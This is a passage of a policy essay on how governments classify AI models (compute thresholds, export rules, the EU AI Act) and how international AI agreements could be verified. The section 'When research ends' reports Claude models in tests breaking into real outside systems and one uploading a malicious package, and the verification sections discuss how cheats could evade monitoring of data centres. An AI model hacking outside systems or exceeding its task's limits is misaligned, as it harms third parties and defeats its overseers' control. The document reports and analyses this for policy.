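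The order did not specify the numerical precision for measuring computing speed, which matters near the threshold. Huawei's Horinger campus, with an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, would fall just below the threshold at 16 bits and well above it at 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast. A company could also have stayed under the threshold by spreading its chips over several data centres, as developers increasingly do.

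President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same general threshold as the order, 10²⁶ operations.

### Size, openness and country together

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the most ambitious attempt so far to combine several classifications. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed permission to send the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more to many countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could have deployed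 such weights abroad without a licence, except in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

The controls exempted open-weight models. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those above the compute threshold, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. A model's legal category therefore depended on what other companies released. If Alibaba had published the weights of a model that outperformed an American company's closed model, the controls would no longer have covered the American model.

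There was also a practical reason to exempt open weights. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that export and investment controls apply to transactions, and anyone can download published software without one. Chinese military researchers, for example, fine-tuned Meta's Llama without needing an American supplier.

For chips, the rule sorted countries into three groups. Certain allies faced few limits, and embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal. For all other countries, officials would normally approve applications until the country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Large data centre companies from the United States and allied countries could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. Companies with this authorisation had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries,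 and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status".

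A year after the announcement, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Congress should have received for review. BIS had meanwhile sent a replacement to the White House in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). For 18 months, exporters had to plan around a rule that was still in effect but that officials had promised not to enforce.

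### From the model to the customer

BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this removed the export category for model weights, along with its 10²⁶ test. The new restrictions sort customers instead of models.

Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, they would need about ten years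 to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies even to customers who could not train a frontier model from scratch in any useful time, though they could fine-tune one or run it for many users.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from renting abroad chips they could not have shipped home. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces the older headquarters test to November 2023 and notes that exporters need a licence even if the Chinese company's office is in another country. BIS also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted, but exempted qualifying customers with American headquarters. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia with identical chips can now face different rules if their parent companies are based in different countries.

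Origin here refers to the buyer's origin, which does not show what the buyer will do with the chips. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese missile designer that rent the same number of chips need the same licence. Officials can tell them apart only when reviewing their applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave officials more room to do so by moving certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Reviewers rely mostly on what the applicant and its customers choose to disclose.

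### A classified test

The federal government has moved from classifying AI models by the number of operations used to train them to classifying them by their cyber abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that Trump signed in June, told agencies to develop a classified test of these abilities by 1 August. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

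Testing the ability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which can miss a small model that is good at hacking. But secrecy means that a developer needs the government's help to find out whether its model is covered, and a foreign government cannot check the classification, so the category can do little to reassure rivals. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

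It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies may therefore be less free to decline the voluntary scheme than the order suggests.

### Chinese models in government

American limits on Chinese models in government often apply to named developers. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices in January 2025. That December, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment firm that backs it.

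A list of names is easy to apply to an app but harder to apply to weights. An agency that bars DeepSeek's chatbot might still buy an American coding tool built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Kimi. The supplier's name and address would not reveal where the weights came from. To prevent such purchases, a law would have to define model lineage, and officials would depend heavily on suppliers to disclose it truthfully.

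These limits apply to the government's own systems, not to those of private companies, so Airbnb can run Qwen for customer support. A supplier to the Pentagon may still have to explain where its software came from.

### The EU's two lines

The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Lenhart and colleagues stress that this is only an indication. A model that transcribes speech can exceed this threshold and still be too narrow to qualify as general-purpose.

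Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers have fewer of these duties. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes it poses systemic risk, and open-source developers lose their exemption. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

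Engineers estimate training compute by counting six operations per parameter for each training token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Both fall below the threshold for systemic risk, which is meant to find the most powerful models and will miss many that armies consider good enough. The Chinese army has named both the Qwen and DeepSeek families in purchasing notices.

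The Act uses a civilian-military distinction only to limit its scope. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a product with both military and civilian customers is still covered for its civilian uses. By contrast, American chip controls on China treat possible military use as a reason to restrict civilian sales too.

Once someone builds a model into a system, the Act sorts the system by its intended use, and uses such as marking students' work count as high-risk. Lenhart and colleagues describe a teacher who decides to mark essays with a general-purpose chatbot. The teacher or the school might then become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with duties that only the developer has the knowledge to carry out. Hickey's point that the user determines what a system is makes sense as a description, but applying it in law can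 assign duties to the person least able to carry them out.

### When research ends

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. This lets laboratories experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype. The exclusion is also based on the assumption that a model does little harm before it reaches the market.

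In 2026, several models caused harm during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

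The lawyers have a plausible but difficult case for the exemption. Article 2 denies it to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data. That definition describes a company deliberately testing its product in the field. A test that was supposed to stay in a simulation but accidentally reached a stranger's server doesn't fit well as either a real-world trial or a simulated one. The exemption would also be harder to claim if the company was already selling the model it was testing.

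Biden's order, by contrast, would have required a developer to report a large training run while still planning it, and to describe how it would protect the run from attack. This would not have prevented a badly configured test, but the government would have known that the model existed. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before the European rule applied, and the rule might never cover a state programme that sold nothing.

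A better boundary for agents would depend on which systems a model can affect. The duties to contain it and report incidents could begin once developers give it tools that could affect outside computers, even by mistake, regardless of launch plans. Documentation and copyright duties could wait until the model goes on sale.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵, a year from now. If the rate held, later years would look like this:

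| Years later | Operations needed for the same result | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | On the line | Yes |
| **1** | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| **2** | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| **3** | 4.6 × 10²³ | No | No |

The same ability would fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the European one after about 15 months. At this rate, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations when Biden issued his order in October 2023 would require about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, slightly more than three years later. That is only four times the level at which the EU starts to classify a model as general-purpose. The estimate is an average over many models and tests, so the computation needed for some dangerous abilities may fall more slowly or faster.

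A 10²⁶ line would miss some of the leading models as well as their cheaper imitators. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His figures do not show whether those models were above 10²⁵, so the European line may still have caught them. But they weaken one defence of the 10²⁶ line, which is that it was meant to pick out the leading models of the day rather than mark a fixed level of danger. That defence assumes the leaders should stay above the line if companies keep spending more on training, which was plausible in 2023.

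He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. An outside regulator would have needed Anthropic's own figures to know which models were covered. A foreign government cannot demand those figures, so a compute threshold is even harder for it to apply.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as training. California includes fine-tuning and other later changes to an existing model, so a developer who starts from someone else's base model has to add in the base model's compute. A model's size under the law therefore depends partly on which model it was built from. Lenhart and colleagues note that the California definition may miss the computing power a model uses to reason after its release, small models distilled from large ones, and groups of small models working together. They also warn that a threshold may encourage developers to stay just below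 it without making their models safer.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Compute thresholds remain popular because a developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, when no test of dangerous abilities can yet be run. A numerical threshold also lets small companies be certain that most of the rules do not apply to them, and the rules fall mainly on developers rich enough to afford the paperwork.

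Defenders therefore treat the threshold as a first filter that is easy to apply. It determines which developers have to answer questions, and tests of the model then determine what else they must do. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some time on a report. Lenhart and colleagues find the EU's use of computing power and type of output as criteria understandable, because no definition will fit every case and the Commission can change its guidelines more easily than the law.

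The defence works only if the filter misses few dangerous models, because nobody tests the ones it lets through. The old American threshold of 10²⁶ no longer meets that condition, because some frontier models now fall below it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but one of 4 × 10²³ would catch many ordinary models, including the Qwen and DeepSeek models above, so the filter would no longer save the regulator much work.

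Keeping a threshold and adding other ways to cover a model makes more sense. The EU lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold, and lets developers argue that a model above it poses no such risk. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year and can recommend changes. The classified American test could provide a third route if the government were willing to use its results for more than voluntary cooperation. None of these arrangements identifies military AI, but lawmakers did not set the thresholds for that purpose.

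### For and against judging by country

One argument for country-based rules is that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. If an exporter cannot find out whether a Chinese customer will train a shopping assistant or a targeting aid, a licence that depends on the customer's stated purpose gives the customer a reason to lie. The location of the customer's headquarters is much easier to check. Country also matters in its own right, because a government can order companies on its territory to hand over data or help its army, and a contract with a foreign buyer may not protect against that.

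The drawback of such a rule is that it affects everyone in the category on suspicion alone. A ban on all the organisations that Strider and SCSP linked to China's AI data centres, for example, would have covered up to 768 with no documented ties to the army, the defence industry or sanctioned bodies. Some of those probably have ties that nobody has found, and officials who expect a war may accept the harm to the rest. But a ban can also push companies closer to their own government, as Max warned about securitization.

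Country of origin is also a poor guide to much of a model's behaviour, since tests have found that models from the same country can differ greatly in security. Companies can also relocate. A start-up founded in Beijing can reincorporate in Singapore with the same engineers, so a rule based on a company's address will not cover it unless officials also trace its owners.

Open weights make country-based rules harder to justify, because the developer's government cannot control who downloads them. Biden's 2023 order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the question. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024) says that rivals could build military and intelligence tools on American open models without the developers' knowledge, and save the money and chips needed to train their own. That would weaken the export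 controls on chips. It also says that open American models could strengthen alliances, spread American technology, and make developing countries less likely to adopt a rival's models.

OpenAI told NTIA that it was able to disrupt state-linked hackers because they were using its closed models, which it could monitor. NTIA also inferred from the case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It concluded that the extra military risk from open weights was unknown, and the wider report recommended collecting evidence before restricting them.

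That analysis assumed that American open models were ahead of most closed models made elsewhere. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Restricting American weights would now deny the Chinese army much less, because it can download Qwen or DeepSeek. The commercial and diplomatic argument for publishing American models is also stronger now. An American government worried about foreign dependence on Chinese AI might do more by supporting a good open alternative than by restricting one.

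The argument could change again if an American company wanted to publish a model far ahead of anything available in China. The extra risk that NTIA asked about would then be greater, and would depend on the gap between that model and the best one already public. The abandoned Diffusion Rule used a similar comparison to exempt weaker closed models from control. A government could apply the same comparison to open releases by testing a model against the best published one before its weights go online, since no export rule can recall them afterwards.

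## Policy analysis: could an AI agreement be checked?

A government can demand training records from its own companies, but not from a rival's. It would need the rival to agree to limits, and then some way of checking that the rival kept to them. Hickey makes four proposals for managing military AI between states:

- red lines that neither side's models may cross
- information sharing, so that each side knows more about what the other's models can do
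- verification by national technical means, the satellites, radar and other sensors with which one state watches another without its help
- limits on weapons platforms such as missiles and drones

For red lines, governments could keep military models specialised, so that they differ clearly from commercial ones. They could also prohibit particular abilities, such as self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Specialisation would be a change of course, because both the Pentagon and the Chinese army have since sought general-purpose commercial models. A ban on self-replication is more promising because it would apply to all models, so inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish military models from commercial ones, although it wouldn't restrict the use of AI for targeting.

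Hickey proposes a Digital Treaty on Open Skies for sharing information. The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, members would test one another's models with structured evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Hickey would begin with allies, and have the United States and China begin with less sensitive subjects.

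States can already test any publicly available model, as the American government did with DeepSeek and Kimi. The treaty would be most useful for unreleased and military models, which states least want to share. Hickey gives the example of a government that discovers its model can track mobile nuclear launchers and keeps the result to itself. The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because a camera over an airfield records whatever is parked there, but testers would see only the model the host gave them, which might not be the one its army uses.

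Hickey expects the most from national technical means because he thinks AI can make satellite images and sensor readings easier to search and harder to fake. He admits there is little research on this. Even good pictures of a data centre may show its size but not its purpose, as at Horinger.

Limits on weapons platforms would be easier to check than limits on AI because inspectors can see a missile or a drone. A cap on the number of drones would work whatever software they ran, but it would leave each side free to make every drone better at choosing targets.

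### Where the missile analogy fails

Hickey's model for an AI agreement is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the other side destroy them. Hickey thinks the treaty was possible because both governments considered the missiles destabilising and each was confident that it could identify the other's. An AI agreement would need to meet the same two conditions. Counting would work only for physical things such as chips, data centres or drones.

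Inspectors can count missiles, which have serial numbers and can be permanently destroyed, but counting does not work for AI models. A deleted model may survive as a copy on another drive, and an operator can replace the model in a weapon after the inspectors have left.

INF inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they did this by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. The method worked because the missiles differed physically. If a bank and an army download the same copy of Qwen, however, the two files are identical, so no instrument could tell them apart.

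Hickey suggests that states might inspect one another's data centres, but says the idea needs more development before anyone can judge whether it is feasible. Researchers have since worked on it in two long studies from 2025, one led from the research organisation RAND and the other from Oxford.

### Six ways to check a data centre

In the RAND study, Baker and colleagues consider only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so most smaller projects would go unchecked. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than Alibaba needed to train Qwen3-32B.

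Operators would declare their large AI jobs, and inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The operator did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The operator's known data centres did no other large job.
- The country had no hidden data centres.

A cheat will choose the method that inspectors check least well. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching an undeclared computing job in a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat would build a hidden one, and the real chance of detection would be 30 per cent.

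Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four things.

The first layer uses security features in the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could make the chip keep a signed record of the code and data that produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, can let an inspector run a test on secret data and see only the result. This layer gives the most direct view of a chip's work, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

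The second layer is network taps, separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with the data the declared job should have produced. Both sides could examine the design of a simple tap. Operators could add some versions to existing data centres, but the most thorough would require new hardware beside each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would keep a record of a cluster's traffic that both sides could trust. The device is still a schematic design, and the proposal does not address hidden data centres.

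The third layer measures physical signals such as power use. Inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips had done and check that the declared jobs accounted for it. They would also rerun random pieces of the declared training on computers they trusted, to see whether the results matched. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing a determined cheat could hide.

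The other three layers depend mainly on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular meetings with inspectors, ways to report anonymously and perhaps financial rewards. These programmes need no new technology, and a large project has many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini.

Interviews, the fifth layer, might expose a violation even if no employee wanted to report it, because employees who agree on a false story may still contradict one another. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

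The last layer is national intelligence, including human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. It can work without the inspected state's cooperation. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating.

Several layers are better than one only if the same trick does not defeat them all. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre. If their failures were independent, their combined chance would be 66 per cent. But a small team of loyal and closely watched staff could defeat all three at once, leaving the chance not far above 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. The three technical layers do not depend on staff talking, but most of the technology still has to be built or tested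 against a serious adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that such checks are feasible in principle but unevenly developed.

### Data centres in a few years, weapons much later

The Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compares what states could check immediately with what they could check after five years of serious effort:

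| Type of agreement | Example | Checkable now? | After five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer knowledge** | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| **Transfer resources** | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| **Pool resources** | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
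| **Prepare for emergencies** | Detecting and stopping dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate data centres** | Rules for training and running models | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI weapons** | Rules for the AI in a drone | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is more impressive because Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover.

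Their method depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that a computer calculates from some data. It does not reveal the data, but the owner can use it later to prove that they have produced the same data and not a doctored version. Checking would work as follows:

1. Equipment that both sides have inspected makes commitments to the code, data and models that a data centre uses.
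2. The operator sends the material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
3. Software there confirms that the material matches the commitments and tests whether it obeys the rules.
4. Inspectors receive the results, and neither side sees the other's secrets.

One version of this method needs confidential-computing features that some AI chips already have. The other makes its commitments in network equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and deploy such equipment in as little as several months, though they also say many questions remain about doing so at scale. That estimate seems optimistic given the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list for network taps. Baker and colleagues also count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as full layers of verification, whereas Harack and colleagues think personnel are too unreliable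 to verify an agreement on their own. However, people may be the main means available for checking a deal in the next year or two.

The laboratory work on power readings could identify training but not its purpose. Both studies go further, because a test inside the neutral data centre could examine the training data itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty might restrict large models specialised for military purposes by limiting the use of weapons data. Negotiators would then have to define weapons data, and cryptography could not help them decide how to classify satellite pictures that both companies and armies use.

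Weapons are harder to regulate because they move, contain secrets and receive frequent software updates. Harack and colleagues consider several approaches, such as having inspectors confirm that a drone's AI has no connection to the trigger, or that its computer is too weak for full autonomy. But a remote automated system could still send the order to fire, and almost any design detail revealed during an inspection might help an enemy defeat the drone.

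Checking the model itself is harder still, since a state could load a different one afterwards. Hardware that permanently tied one model to one drone would prevent this, but nobody is known to have built it, and it would rule out the updates armies depend on. A more practical idea is for weapons to log what they do. The state would send cryptographic commitments to the logs immediately and reveal the full logs later, perhaps years after a war. Human inspectors would probably still have to see some of the logs, and would learn about the state's operations from them.

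The most prominent pledge on military AI so far would be hard to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how this will work. Even an inspector in the command room might struggle to tell an officer who weighed the AI's advice from one who approved it automatically. But the pledge may not depend entirely on checking. Fujimoto and Benz argue that each country has reason to want humans in charge on the other side, because a fully autonomous system might be more dangerous than a hostile general.

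### How monitoring can create distrust

Even if the technology for checking data centres works, states may refuse to let rivals use it. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on specified chips. Laboratories and cloud companies keep records that show whether anyone has altered them. A joint secretariat compares these records with lists of chips and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy.

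The treaty would give each country warning of what the other was doing, but it would not stop either from training larger models. Daley thinks both countries might want that warning if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

He then describes how the checking could go wrong:

1. Monitoring reveals secrets. While measuring a training run, inspectors may learn how quickly a laboratory experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.
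2. The inspected state restricts access to protect those secrets.
3. The other state has less evidence and becomes less sure that its rival is complying.
4. Opponents of the treaty in that state cite the doubt and demand more access, which would reveal more secrets.

Advances in AI can speed this up, because better software extracts more from the same records. A state has to consider what a rival might infer in ten years from data it hands over today. In the earlier example of a monitored chip, false alarms outnumbered correct ones. Each false alarm could make matters worse by prompting a request for access that the inspected state would regard as spying.

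Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

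Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is to separate evidence that a state is complying from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Under the treaty he imagines, a filtered report might confirm that a run stayed below the threshold without revealing the model, the customer or the laboratory's schedule.

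Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which is a fairly concrete design for such a filter. Daley would accept that cryptography can limit what passes through a particular channel, but he calls it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do so against a hostile state. A filter also would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and intercepted messages. This concern is in some tension with the proposal by Baker and colleagues, whose sixth layer relies on those same agencies to catch cheats. However, states would spy on one another even without a treaty, so a filter could still be worthwhile if it limited the extra exposure that the treaty caused.

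The cycle is not inevitable, since both sides accepted intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty. Inspectors could check a missile base without learning much about the rest of the economy. But a data centre may serve a bank, a laboratory and an intelligence agency at once, so inspecting it could reveal more, which makes Daley's argument more worrying for AI.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models a stricter agreement, a pause in frontier AI. Countries can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring allows cooperation to last until about month 32. If Daley is right, the cost includes lost secrets and may rise as AI gets better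 at analysing the records, which would make cooperation end sooner.

Timing also matters for Daley's treaty. If inspectors discover an undeclared training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to give warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, quick challenges, and penalties that both sides have agreed on in advance.

### Counting training runs without judging their purpose

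Under Daley's treaty, a company building a shopping assistant and an army building a targeting model would make the same kind of declaration for any training run above the threshold. Nobody would have to decide whether a run is civilian or military, which avoids the distinguishability problem at the centre of Hickey's paper. A state also could not hide a large military project behind a commercial purpose, because it would have to declare the run whatever the purpose.

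The disadvantage is that such a treaty would leave military use unregulated. An army could declare a large training run, follow every rule and then use the finished model to select targets. The Pentagon's use of Claude in Iran would not have broken the treaty, and neither would the Chinese army's plan to use DeepSeek for cyber attack exercises.

Much military work would not require a declaration. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of military text takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could perform in a day and a half. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would require a declaration only for runs at least about two million times larger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing limits on military models, that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses.

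Notice of large training runs could still reduce some of the fear that military AI causes. A government that knew when its rival was training a much more capable model would have time to prepare, whatever the model was for. It would also have less reason to assume the worst about every new data centre. The government could better estimate how soon a new capability might arrive, but it would learn little about how its rival intended to use that capability.

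Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power for military AI alone, which is almost the reverse of Daley's treaty. They want to avoid holding back civilian innovation. They also suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, though they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Even if it is correct, inspectors would have to know which systems were military. A state could train a model as a commercial product, outside the limit, and give it to the army afterwards.

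Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI. They compare AI with biology, where governments and private companies both do the work, many countries have the skills, and most research is dual-use. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

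Their paper mainly calls for AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control. Diplomats know how to negotiate inspections, but they need people who understand models to define dangerous abilities, design tests and build safeguards against tampering. Fujimoto and Benz also take seriously the objection that transparency can expose a country's weaknesses. If arms control is too risky for now, they recommend that states develop AI cautiously and keep talking.

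Daley's precedent for involving scientists early is an international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies measure what a monitoring system detects, how quickly it does so and what secrets it leaks. Researchers could do this before any treaty existed, but they could not decide how much doubt a government should accept, which was the question behind the dispute over three inspections or seven.

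Confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact instead of limits, need much less verification. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that they also began a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. If an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, officials could use the incident channel without first agreeing whether the system was civilian or military, though they would still have to decide whether to believe what the other side told them.
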